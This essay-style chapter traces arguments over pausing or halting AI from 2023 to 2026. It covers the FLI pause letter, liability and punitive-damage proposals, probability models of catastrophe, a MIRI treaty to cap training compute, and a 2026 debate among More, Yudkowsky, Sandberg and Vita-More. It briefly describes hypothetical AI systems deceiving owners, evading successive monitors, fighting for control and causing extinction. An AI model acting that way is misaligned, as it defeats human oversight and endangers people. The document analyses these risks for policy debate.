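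## Max More on the AI pause, and liability as an alternative, 2023

### The open letter of March 2023

The argument about extinction reached a mass audience in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

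Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". They also specified a standard of proof, which More never did. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write safety protocols, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard, and hardly any technology could meet it. But a footnote supports it with an international principle that AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a far easier standard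 to meet. Cars, for example, kill people every day, but few drivers would call the risk of driving to work unreasonable. A laboratory that wanted to comply could not have known which standard applied.

In other respects the letter is closer to More's principle than the Wingspread statement was. The signatories wanted the required confidence to increase with the size of a system's potential effects, the kind of sliding threshold that More's part 7 lacks. Their pause had a time limit, covered only one kind of research and would have left everyone free to use GPT-4. They did not want "a pause on AI development in general", so the letter is also a version of the AI exception. Their many requests included "liability for AI-caused harm", which More would soon recommend too.

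*WilliamKiely's Shortform* quotes a book's account of two people who rejected the letter for opposite reasons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was somewhat hopeful because the few leading developers all knew each other, and he feared that a moratorium would leave everyone "beholden to random actors". Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to ban frontier development outright, and to bomb rogue data centres if necessary.

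### More's essay and David Wood's reply

By June More had published an essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He asked readers to weigh the enormous benefits of advanced AI as well as its dangers, listed the obstacles to an AI catastrophe, and ended with some cautionary measures. In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) praised the essay but objected to three things in it. More replied in a comment three days later.

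Wood thought More had left readers with a choice between stopping advanced AI and rushing ahead. He compared the benefits of AI to a fertile valley across a dangerous river, where travellers can look for a place to build a bridge instead of turning back or wading straight in. More rejected this reading, with some justification. He pointed out that his measures would slow AI compared with doing nothing, and that someone who wanted AI as fast as possible would have exempted AI companies from liability. He had proposed to "hold creators and users of AI accountable" through existing liability law, including product recalls, and through property law, contract law and insurance.

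More and Wood also disagreed about regulation. More had written that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error and therefore "reduces learning". Wood answered that regulators could allow trial and error where the worst outcome was "harm", which is local and leaves people wiser, and forbid it where the outcome could be "ruin", which is global. This is a milder form of Yudkowsky's 2005 objection, and it deserved a direct answer.

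More replied that he had mainly wanted to avoid "a central Department of AI", because he thought the incentives of such agencies almost always lead them to regulate in harmful ways. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example and recommended the work of the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how self-interest shapes government. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

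But over-caution and capture are different failures. Critics of nuclear regulation complain that it made reactors so expensive that power companies burned coal instead. A captured agency would be more likely to approve whatever the biggest AI companies wanted, or to write rules that only they could afford to follow. Both are good reasons to distrust a Department of AI. However, someone who fears extinction could see the danger of capture as a reason for a stricter law that leaves officials less discretion, such as a simple ban. AI companies have bad incentives too, since their owners keep the profits from a success but would share the losses from a disaster with everyone else.

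### Multiplying or adding probabilities

More wrote that Wood's remaining objection, about probabilities, gave him the most to think about. His essay quotes the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that supposedly all have to hold before AI causes a catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (able to pursue goals on its own), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Multiplying eight probabilities gives a small number even if none of them is very small. Wood objected that AI could lead to catastrophe in many separate ways, whose probabilities add up instead. Hackers might take it over, its design might contain a flaw, or several AIs might interact in a way nobody foresaw.

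Suppose the eight conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. If each has a probability of 50%, the probability that all eight hold is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. At 80% each, it is about 17%. Now suppose there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 5%. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. This is nearly fifty times the risk from eight conditions at 50% each, even though each route is much less likely than each condition.

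The structure of the model matters this much because Krishnan's list leads to disaster only if all eight conditions hold, while any one of Wood's routes is enough to cause it.

Three of Krishnan's conditions don't look necessary. Two companies' AIs could cause a disaster together, so the AI need not be unique. Human engineers could improve the AI, so it need not improve itself. An AI powerful enough to resist people openly would not need to deceive them. If each condition has a 50% probability, dropping these three raises the combined probability from 0.4% to about 3%.

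The conditions are probably not independent either. For example, an AI with real intelligence is more likely to be able to deceive people and is harder to control. Suppose there is a 50% probability that the AI has real intelligence, and that each of the other seven conditions has a 90% probability if it does and a 10% probability if it doesn't. Each of the eight conditions then has a 50% probability on its own, but the probability that they all hold is 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 24%. That is about sixty times what it would be if the conditions were independent.

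Wood's method can similarly exaggerate the risk. If his four routes share a single cause, so that either all or none happen, the total is 5%, not 18.5%. He also wrote that humanity's demise would come from a combination of adverse developments in "two or more" of the factors on one of his slides, which partly involves multiplying probabilities. If a disaster requires at least two of four independent failures, each with a 5% chance, its probability is 1.4%.

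| Model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Eight independent conditions at 50% each, all necessary | 0.4% |
| Eight independent conditions at 80% each, all necessary | 17% |
| Eight conditions at 50% each, all necessary, seven of them closely tied to the first | 24% |
| Four independent routes at 5% each, any one sufficient | 18.5% |
| Four independent failures at 5% each, at least two necessary | 1.4% |

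A sensible estimate would use both methods, multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each route and then combining the routes. With four independent routes of four steps each, and a 50% chance for each step, the chance that at least one route is completed is about 23%.

More conceded part of this. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had presented his own list of factors as obstacles instead of multiplying them. He agreed that adding "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks. But he still thought multiplying was mostly appropriate for the specific scenario of AI doom that some people were "loudly proclaiming", and he suspected that he and Wood were talking about different risks.

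This is reasonable for one detailed scenario, but a government needs to know the total risk of catastrophe. If AI could also kill everyone in other ways, the scenario's probability is only a lower limit on that total. The choice of model matters under More's own principle, because part 7 allows restrictions only against harms of significant probability. An official might dismiss a 0.4% risk but would find it hard to dismiss one of 18.5%. Even a 0.4% risk amounts to about 31 million deaths on average in a population of eight billion.

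### Learning by using AI

More's complaint that precaution reduces learning has a counterpart in economics. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the Toronto economist Joshua Gans responded to the pause letter with a model in which a government chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The government initially assigns a probability *μ* to AI being harmful, and it can find out only by letting people use it. If AI is harmful, adoption by half of the economy in the first period has a 50% chance of revealing the harm, and full adoption is certain to reveal it.

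Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and both periods count equally. A government that could not learn anything would allow AI only if *μ* was below 25%. At 30%, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. By the second period, the government knows whether AI is safe. There is a 70% chance that it is, in which case people keep using it and gain 1. Otherwise, they give it up. The expected total over both periods is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so it is better to go ahead.

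When adoption is reversible, going ahead is better than never adopting AI if

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*),

where *δ* is the weight of the second period compared with the first. In the example, the limit is 40%. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the payoffs in the model. The slip exaggerates how much risk is worth taking, but learning still favours faster adoption.)

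The result changes if people can't give AI up once they depend on it. At 30%, full adoption loses 0.2 in both periods, and even the best partial adoption loses a little on average, so the government should not start. At 20%, a government that could not learn would allow full adoption at once, but one that can learn should begin with about two-thirds adoption. At 27%, a government that can learn should begin with about 45% adoption, although one that could not learn would not begin. Irreversibility therefore makes optimists more careful, but mild pessimists may still have a reason to try AI on a limited scale.

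Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms before the public uses the technology. In that case, the need to learn is no reason to adopt the technology quickly, and if adoption is irreversible, an optimist has a reason to wait for the results. He thinks laboratories are good at finding direct effects but may miss effects that depend on how people behave. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and change people's behaviour only once millions use it.

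His main concern was with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The model suits these harms because the government survives them and can respond in the second period. It gives much less support to learning by doing when the damage is enormous. If *d* is 1,000 instead of 4, the highest acceptable risk is 0.1% without learning and only 0.2% with it, even if adoption is fully reversible. Learning prevents the second loss but not the first, and after an extinction there would be no second period to apply it in.

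Gans also described the letter as advocating a pause on adopting AI, when the signatories had asked only for a pause in training more powerful systems. People could have gone on learning from GPT-4 for the whole six months, so someone who accepts his argument about learning could still support the pause. Max More could reply that the flaws of a more powerful system may appear only when people use it. This is probably true, but it also makes learning by doing dangerous if one of those flaws could be fatal.

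### Liability in place of a regulator

More's main substitute for a regulator was liability. As with the gas wells, the prospect of paying for harm gives a company a reason to prevent it, and the company doesn't need an official's permission to sell its products.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, found support for this in a second model, in which researchers can develop two competing technologies and either may be harmful. He compared four policies for a technology that has proved harmful: banning research on it, banning its use, taxing its use, and making companies liable for damage after it occurs. Liability did at least as well as the tax, which did at least as well as the ban on use. The ban on research came last. Liability has an advantage because companies will take account of harms that they suspect but nobody has proved, whereas officials in the model can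 impose a tax or a ban only once they know of the harm.

This ranking assumes that the harm is moderate, no larger than the benefit of the technology once researchers have improved it. Gans concluded that "for very high levels of harm, prohibitions may become optimal". Liability can also discourage useful inventions, which More would have to count as a drawback. In his paper on adoption, Gans cites the economists Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

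A more serious weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $5 billion from a system that has a 1% chance of killing a million people. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that American agencies use, the expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A company that cared only about money would go ahead, even though the expected harm is twenty times the profit.

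The legal scholar Gabriel Weil called such harms "practically non-compensable" in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). They include extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and disasters too large for any plausible insurance policy to cover, such as one that kills a million people. Weil proposes punitive damages. If a company caused a smaller harm in a way that showed it had also risked a catastrophe, the court would charge it for that risk too. If an accident revealed that the company had taken a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the extra charge would be $1 billion. For the same chance of killing all eight billion people, it would be $8 trillion, which no company could pay.

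*Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American law, also recommends punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. It proposes strict liability for some AI harms, under which victims would not have to prove that the company was careless. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares building frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which courts already hold people strictly liable.

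These proposals go well beyond the "existing liability" that More recommended, and even existing liability turned out to be uncertain. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) said that courts were still unsure whether to treat AI models as products, and proposed a model law to settle the question. By August, OpenAI alone faced a dozen lawsuits, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), with allegations that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and public nuisance. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, was now also campaigning for something close to More's alternative, but had found that governments would have to pass new laws to make it work.

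### Hanson's penalties for near misses

In *Foom Liability*, Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropian circle, tried to extend liability to the risk of a runaway AI. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that its makers lose control. Hanson was less worried about this than many people, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and do little harm if it wasn't. He reasoned that so many things have to go wrong together that there should be many near misses for every catastrophe, such as an AI trying to hide its plans and its owners noticing. If liability made near misses expensive, companies would work to avoid them, which would also make a catastrophe less likely.

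Hanson proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

*H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount, *F* is a number greater than 1, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, large changes in values, fighting the owner for control, and theft.

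Suppose *M* is $10 million, *F* is 3, and an AI does $1 million of damage. The owner pays $11 million if none of the signs contributed, $891 million if four did, and about $72 billion if all eight did.

This list resembles the one in More's essay. In Krishnan's calculation, each additional condition makes a catastrophe less likely, whereas Hanson treats each condition that has already come true as a warning and raises the penalty.

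Whether enough warnings would come before a catastrophe also depends on whether the conditions are independent. If eight independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, near misses, in which six or seven of them hold, are 36 times as common as catastrophes, in which all eight do. If the conditions are strongly correlated, as in the model that gave 24%, near misses are more common overall, at about 25% of cases instead of 14%, but there is only about one for every catastrophe. The first serious incident is then about as likely to be the catastrophe itself as a warning.

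According to Hanson, Yudkowsky nevertheless gave the scheme some credit, saying, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

*Foom Liability* (2023), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, replied to Hanson's post of the same name. Its author at first saw Hanson's rule as a "near total ban" on AI with general human-level abilities, but on reflection preferred it to any likely pause or ban. The author suggested that the most ambitious laboratories should carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and argued that insurers with their own money at stake would study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees. The author guessed that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because nobody could pay for the worst accidents. But the author worried most about overconfident laboratories, which would not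 expect to kill anyone but might still respond to penalties for medium-sized accidents.

The author then guessed what would happen if governments agreed on such a rule internationally:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A leaky ban, which delays AI by one to five years | 55% |
| Little effect, because companies go ahead anyway | 20% |
| A delay of a year or two and more safety research | 10% |
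| Only a few rich companies can afford the insurance | 10% |
| A permanent ban | 5% |

These estimates are rough intuitions, as the author admitted, but a supporter of the rule put a 60% chance on its turning into some kind of ban. This suggests that liability and prohibition may be hard to tell apart in practice. Liability rules held back new small aircraft designs for decades, and that comparison is a warning for anyone who expects liability to leave innovation free.

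### Charging for extinction in advance

None of these schemes makes anyone pay for extinction itself, because no plaintiffs, courts or companies would be left. Insurance doesn't help either. An insurer could sell a policy against human extinction for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay. The people who run AI companies have a personal reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but the threat of damages doesn't strengthen that reason.

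A proposal on LessWrong for "apocalypse insurance" would therefore require AI companies to pay everyone before they take the risk. It starts from the libertarian premise, which More might share, that people may not take their neighbours' property without paying for it, and applies the same rule to gambling with their neighbours' lives. On this view, a company that keeps the winnings while other people bear the losses is doing something close to stealing. The payment is a fee for imposing a risk rather than insurance, which pays out after a loss.

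If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the total is $80 quadrillion, and a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of $800 trillion. The fee would then be $100,000 for every person alive, or about seven years of world economic output. Using a tenth of the value per life, to allow for lower incomes in most countries, would still give $80 trillion. At the higher value, even the 0.4% risk from multiplying eight conditions would cost more than $300 trillion, and a company that could afford $80 billion could pay for a risk of only one in a million.

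At any level of risk that worries advocates of restraint, charging in advance is therefore a ban in practice. At one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million, which a leading laboratory could easily pay. Unlike an ordinary ban, the scheme would let a company reduce its fee by making its system safer. But someone would have to estimate the probability of human extinction with no past cases to go on. Whoever chose between one in a billion and one in a hundred would have as much power as the Department of AI that More fears, and much the same incentives.

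Not all libertarians accept the premises either. Some hold that only an immediate and obvious threat justifies force, because otherwise the authorities could use any vague fear to restrict people. Others would object to an official price for their lives. If everyone has to agree to the price, one person who refuses any sum can stop the project, which makes this version stricter than the pause letter.

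A company might offer people benefits instead of money. Someone who would otherwise die of ageing might accept a 1% risk of death in return for a good chance of a much longer life, and More would want to count that benefit in full. This could reduce the fee the company owes some people, perhaps to nothing. It would leave open what the company owes people who don't want to take the risk and can't opt out.

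The LessWrong proposal was made with no expectation of being adopted, and it favoured a shutdown enforced by governments because no institution exists that could collect the payments. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the institute where Yudkowsky worked in 2005, took a similar view of liability. On 26 November 2025 he testified to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025) that liability was a useful tool on the way to more powerful systems, but would not "ultimately solve the incentives for racing for superintelligence" (openparliament.ca). For a company that expects to win such a race, the prize could be far larger than any damages a court might award.

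## More, Yudkowsky and Sandberg debate a halt to AI, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 Yudkowsky thought that only an international halt would work. That year he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if companies or governments built it with anything like current methods, and that governments should stop anyone from trying. In January 2026 Yudkowsky defended this view against three old acquaintances from the Extropians' mailing list, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More.

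### Free technology and a halt to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with More about most technologies. In *Are you anti-technology?*, part of the book's online supplement, they support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), enhancing human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they accuse the FDA of killing far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by keeping out bad ones.

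They even defend some technologies that harm people who never agreed to the risk. London's coal smoke caused a lot of lung cancer, but they think industrialization was worth it. They treat AI differently because of the scope of the risk, not just the lack of consent. An AI company, they say, would be "gambling the entire human species".

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) turned this into a rule about who should decide. If a product endangers only customers who understand the danger, the decision is theirs. If it might also kill people nearby, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries can try out different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments need a treaty. This is a principled version of the AI exception because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to AI and would also cover an engineered virus. But carbon dioxide from London's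 coal also reached the other side of the planet, so the rule has to depend on how severe a harm is as well as how far it travels.

MIRI staff drafted such a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train an AI. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would be free. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so its training would have been illegal. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

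The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. People could keep using existing chatbots, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

### How long the halt would last

Yudkowsky and Soares want a temporary halt that buys time, possibly several decades. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer "No", partly because researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or somebody would evade the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They would reject a permanent halt even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to "become whatever they wish to be" and to settle the stars.

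Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. These conditions are sensible but so vague that a government could always claim one was unmet, so a halt meant to be temporary could last indefinitely.

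The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, has the opposite worry, that the halt would be temporary. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their wish for superintelligence and a posthuman future. Torres quotes a 2024 MIRI statement that failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday "would be tragic". Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, though Yudkowsky insisted that nobody faces this choice. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* as long as it left worthy successors.

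The accusation of secrecy is exaggerated, since the book's supplement says that the halt should end and that humanity's descendants should be free to change. Torres also claims that they want superintelligence as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a halt lasting decades. But Torres has identified a real difference in aims. Someone who supports the halt to preserve the human species as it is can cooperate with Yudkowsky for now, but would oppose him when the time came to lift it.

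Torres favours a permanent ban, arguing that nobody could guarantee the safety of a system that keeps rewriting itself. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what permanent enforcement would require, Torres needs to explain how people could live under such enforcement.

### The debate of 9 January 2026

In *AI and Human Change* (2025), Vita-More invited people to an unscripted online conversation between "four longtime friends". She thought the public debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration", and she presented More as the advocate of the proactionary principle. Humanity+, a transhumanist organization, sponsored the event.

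Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account by a committed transhumanist who watched the recording and was not persuaded by Yudkowsky. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) covers more of the arguments, but it is an unsigned summary and so a weaker source for what the speakers said.

Both say Yudkowsky's central argument was that engineers can't see how a large language model arrives at its answers, so they can't know what a superintelligence produced by similar methods would want. According to Stellar Moments, he applied this to any opaque system, whatever its design. He added that people had been so careless with opaque AI that he had become more pessimistic about transparent AI too.

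Others replied that language models may serve only as tools for building a more transparent successor. This is possible, but trying to understand AI has its own danger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers who partly understood today's models could use that knowledge to build much more efficient ones long before they knew enough to align them.

The Mindplex writer objected that human beings are black boxes too, and that an interesting world has to include their unpleasant surprises. People do manage to live together without reading each other's minds, but they have a lifetime's experience of how humans behave, and no single untrustworthy person can kill everyone else.

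According to Stellar Moments, More asked why AIs built by many companies, with different starting points and different training, should all end up harming humans. He asked why some wouldn't settle for a moderate outcome or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would be as dangerous as an AI with one. The AIs would only have to want the same land, energy and materials that people need, even if they shared no goal and hated no one.

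This explains how very different AIs could do the same harm, but it assumes that none of their objectives protects people, an assumption More doubted. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of caring about humans. The chance that at least one cares is 65%, which is encouraging if one friendly AI can protect everyone. But if each instead has an independent 10% chance of being hostile, there is also a 65% chance of at least one hostile AI, and one may be enough to kill everyone. Having many different AIs makes people safer only if protecting people is easier than killing them. And if the AIs learn from similar data by similar methods, they may not differ much.

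Sandberg took a middle position. He thought that nobody could prove a messy, changeable system safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might together be good enough. This is the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every safeguard has holes and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. If four independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past them all.

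But an AI that attempted 10,000 dangerous actions would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguards may not be independent either, since an AI clever enough to deceive one monitor is more likely to deceive the next. Stellar Moments reports that Sandberg expected the safeguards to fail eventually. His approach is still good for fraud or ordinary cyberattacks, where people can repair the damage and add another layer, but it is much less reassuring if the first complete failure is fatal.

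Sandberg also contrasted nuclear weapons, which need central control, with computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without it. He thought AI might be somewhere in between. If so, governments could leave most uses of AI to distributed defences and still restrict the few systems that could overwhelm those defences.

Vita-More objected to Yudkowsky's certainty. The description of the Human+ AI Project on her website criticizes metaphors such as the paper-clip maximizer and the black box because they "collapse possibility into inevitability" and ignore the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. This is a fair criticism of the book's title. Kraus (2025) similarly concludes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book's thesis depends on open questions. But a government doesn't need certainty to justify a halt. Scher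 and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough.

Vita-More wanted people to treat alignment as a relationship in which humans and machines both make concessions. According to Mindplex, she told the others that they were good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The four friends could disagree safely because none of them could overpower the other three. A superintelligence might have little reason to bargain with people who had nothing it needed and couldn't resist it.

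### Smarter humans before smarter machines

Yudkowsky's preferred alternative would have fit in on the Extropians' mailing list. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, he and Soares propose using biotechnology to make humans more intelligent, so that future researchers could solve the alignment problem. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might be able to tell, without trial and error, whether a plan will work or merely sounds clever.

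They consider humans a safer starting point than AI because even the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky made a related point in the debate, that people can check whether someone has really become smarter, whereas an AI that says the right things today may not stay friendly once it is far more intelligent.

More had suggested merging with AI in his 2000 answer to Joy. Mindplex reports that the idea came up again in the debate and that Yudkowsky was sceptical of it. People can't merge with a powerful AI until someone has built one, whereas biological enhancement could come first.

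The plan would be slow, however. If it involved altering embryos, children born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, and might then need years or decades to solve the problem. A treatment for adults would be quicker, if anyone discovered one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the plan is very uncertain and that people could reasonably fear a power grab by the enhanced researchers. They also insist that it cannot replace a halt, because even much smarter researchers would probably fail if they had to compete in an arms race.

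### The charge of authoritarian control

More objected that stopping AI everywhere would require a global authoritarian regime. According to Stellar Moments, he considers such a regime an existential threat to human freedom. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which takes a more hopeful view of a world without advanced AI, quotes a commentator with a similar worry, that the global government needed for a ban would increase the risk of "permanent tyranny".

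In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky does not deny that his treaty relies on force, but he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid, as when a state punishes those who break a known law, from force that could strike anyone. He says most people would never notice one more rule against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips and building a superintelligence. One commenter replied that states can be capricious too, especially where officials are used to making exceptions to their own rules.

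Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips for an unmonitored data centre. He thinks other governments should warn North Korea to shut the data centre down, and should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would take that risk. He told the other panellists much the same, and according to Mindplex he would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war.

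Yudkowsky is careful about the wording because critics often shorten his 2023 proposal to "bombing data centres", which could sound like a call for private attacks. His essay responded to a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argued that such violence could not stop AI, since other people and companies would carry on.

His main precedent is the control of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring them. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, he and Soares add that their treaty would forbid governments as well as companies from building superintelligence.

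The comparison with uranium has two weaknesses. AI chips have many lawful uses, whereas uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity. Inspectors can therefore track uranium without watching the people who use the electricity, but an inspector who checks what a chip is doing may learn what its user is doing.

The other weakness is that humanity has survived several failures of nuclear control, including North Korea's building of nuclear bombs, but in Yudkowsky's view it might not survive one failure of an AI halt. If enforcement had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in thirty years would be 26%. Reducing that to 5% would require a yearly chance of no more than about 0.17%. Governments that took these figures seriously would be tempted to watch people much more closely than nuclear inspectors do.

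The hardware needed to train AI determines how closely governments would have to watch. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the largest data centres house hundreds of thousands of chips, use as much power as a small city, and are visible to satellites. Even a secret site with 10,000 chips and diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day. As long as training a leading AI takes over 100,000 chips, governments can look for data centres rather than search people's homes.

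But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a project using 10²² operations, the level below which the treaty requires no approval, could match what takes 10²⁴ today. After about eight years, 16 chips could do in the same time what 100,000 do now. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

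This is why they would ban some research, although they normally consider such bans a bad idea. The ban would directly affect perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, for whom the loss of freedom would be serious even if nobody else noticed. Governments would enforce it through interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence gathering. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that "something would be lost" by limiting private chips.

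If the research ban works, More's charge is therefore too strong against a halt that starts soon and lasts a few decades, but it has much more force against one that starts late or never ends. Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this, since they warn that any plan that doesn't stop development soon would restrict personal freedom more.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom addressed the underlying problem in his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. His hypothesis, which Nielsen (2023) quotes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

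In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from committing a forbidden act. The world also has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. A few people or governments would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom illustrated the danger with "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which physicists had found a simple way to make nuclear weapons. In such a world, a state that couldn't stop a determined individual in time would lose a city, and eventually many cities. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but Nielsen points out that the energy released by a one-kilotonne bomb would cost only around $50,000 as electricity. Bombs are expensive for other reasons, and nobody could have known they would be before anyone understood the physics.

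The hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom did not claim to know that such a technology exists. Nielsen treats the question as open. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "friendly world", in which no likely invention would make the end of civilization almost inevitable, even if states stayed as weak as they are now. More's principle suits a friendly world because people there can correct their mistakes.

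Yudkowsky's treaty would change only part of the default condition. As long as AI needs huge data centres, governments have to cooperate on one technology but don't have to watch every citizen. If a superintelligence ever needed only a laptop, it would resemble an easy nuke, and governments would have to add the kind of preventive policing that could also keep a tyrant in power.

### Restriction as an existential risk

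By Bostrom's definition, a permanent world tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. An ordinary dictatorship wouldn't qualify if people could eventually overthrow it, but one with complete surveillance, no foreign rivals and control of the most advanced technology might last much longer. If it caused enormous suffering, it could be worse than extinction.

Suppose that building superintelligence soon carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that a halt would reduce this to 3% but add a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. If both outcomes are equally bad, the halt lowers the total risk from 10% to 8%, so it is slightly better. If the risk of tyranny is 8% instead, the total rises to 11% and the halt is worse.

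Scher and colleagues would say that this leaves out the danger of tyranny without a halt. If someone built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. If that adds a 4% risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk of going ahead becomes 14%, and the halt is better even in the less favourable case. (All these percentages are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.)

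The treaty's supporters still have reason to worry about its design. Scher and colleagues recommend multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency, but the executive council they propose would start with only the United States and China. They want few parties to be able to modify the agreement because that makes it easier to adapt. But two governments could then widen the definition of dangerous research, and most of the people affected would have no vote in either country.

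### Predictions and values

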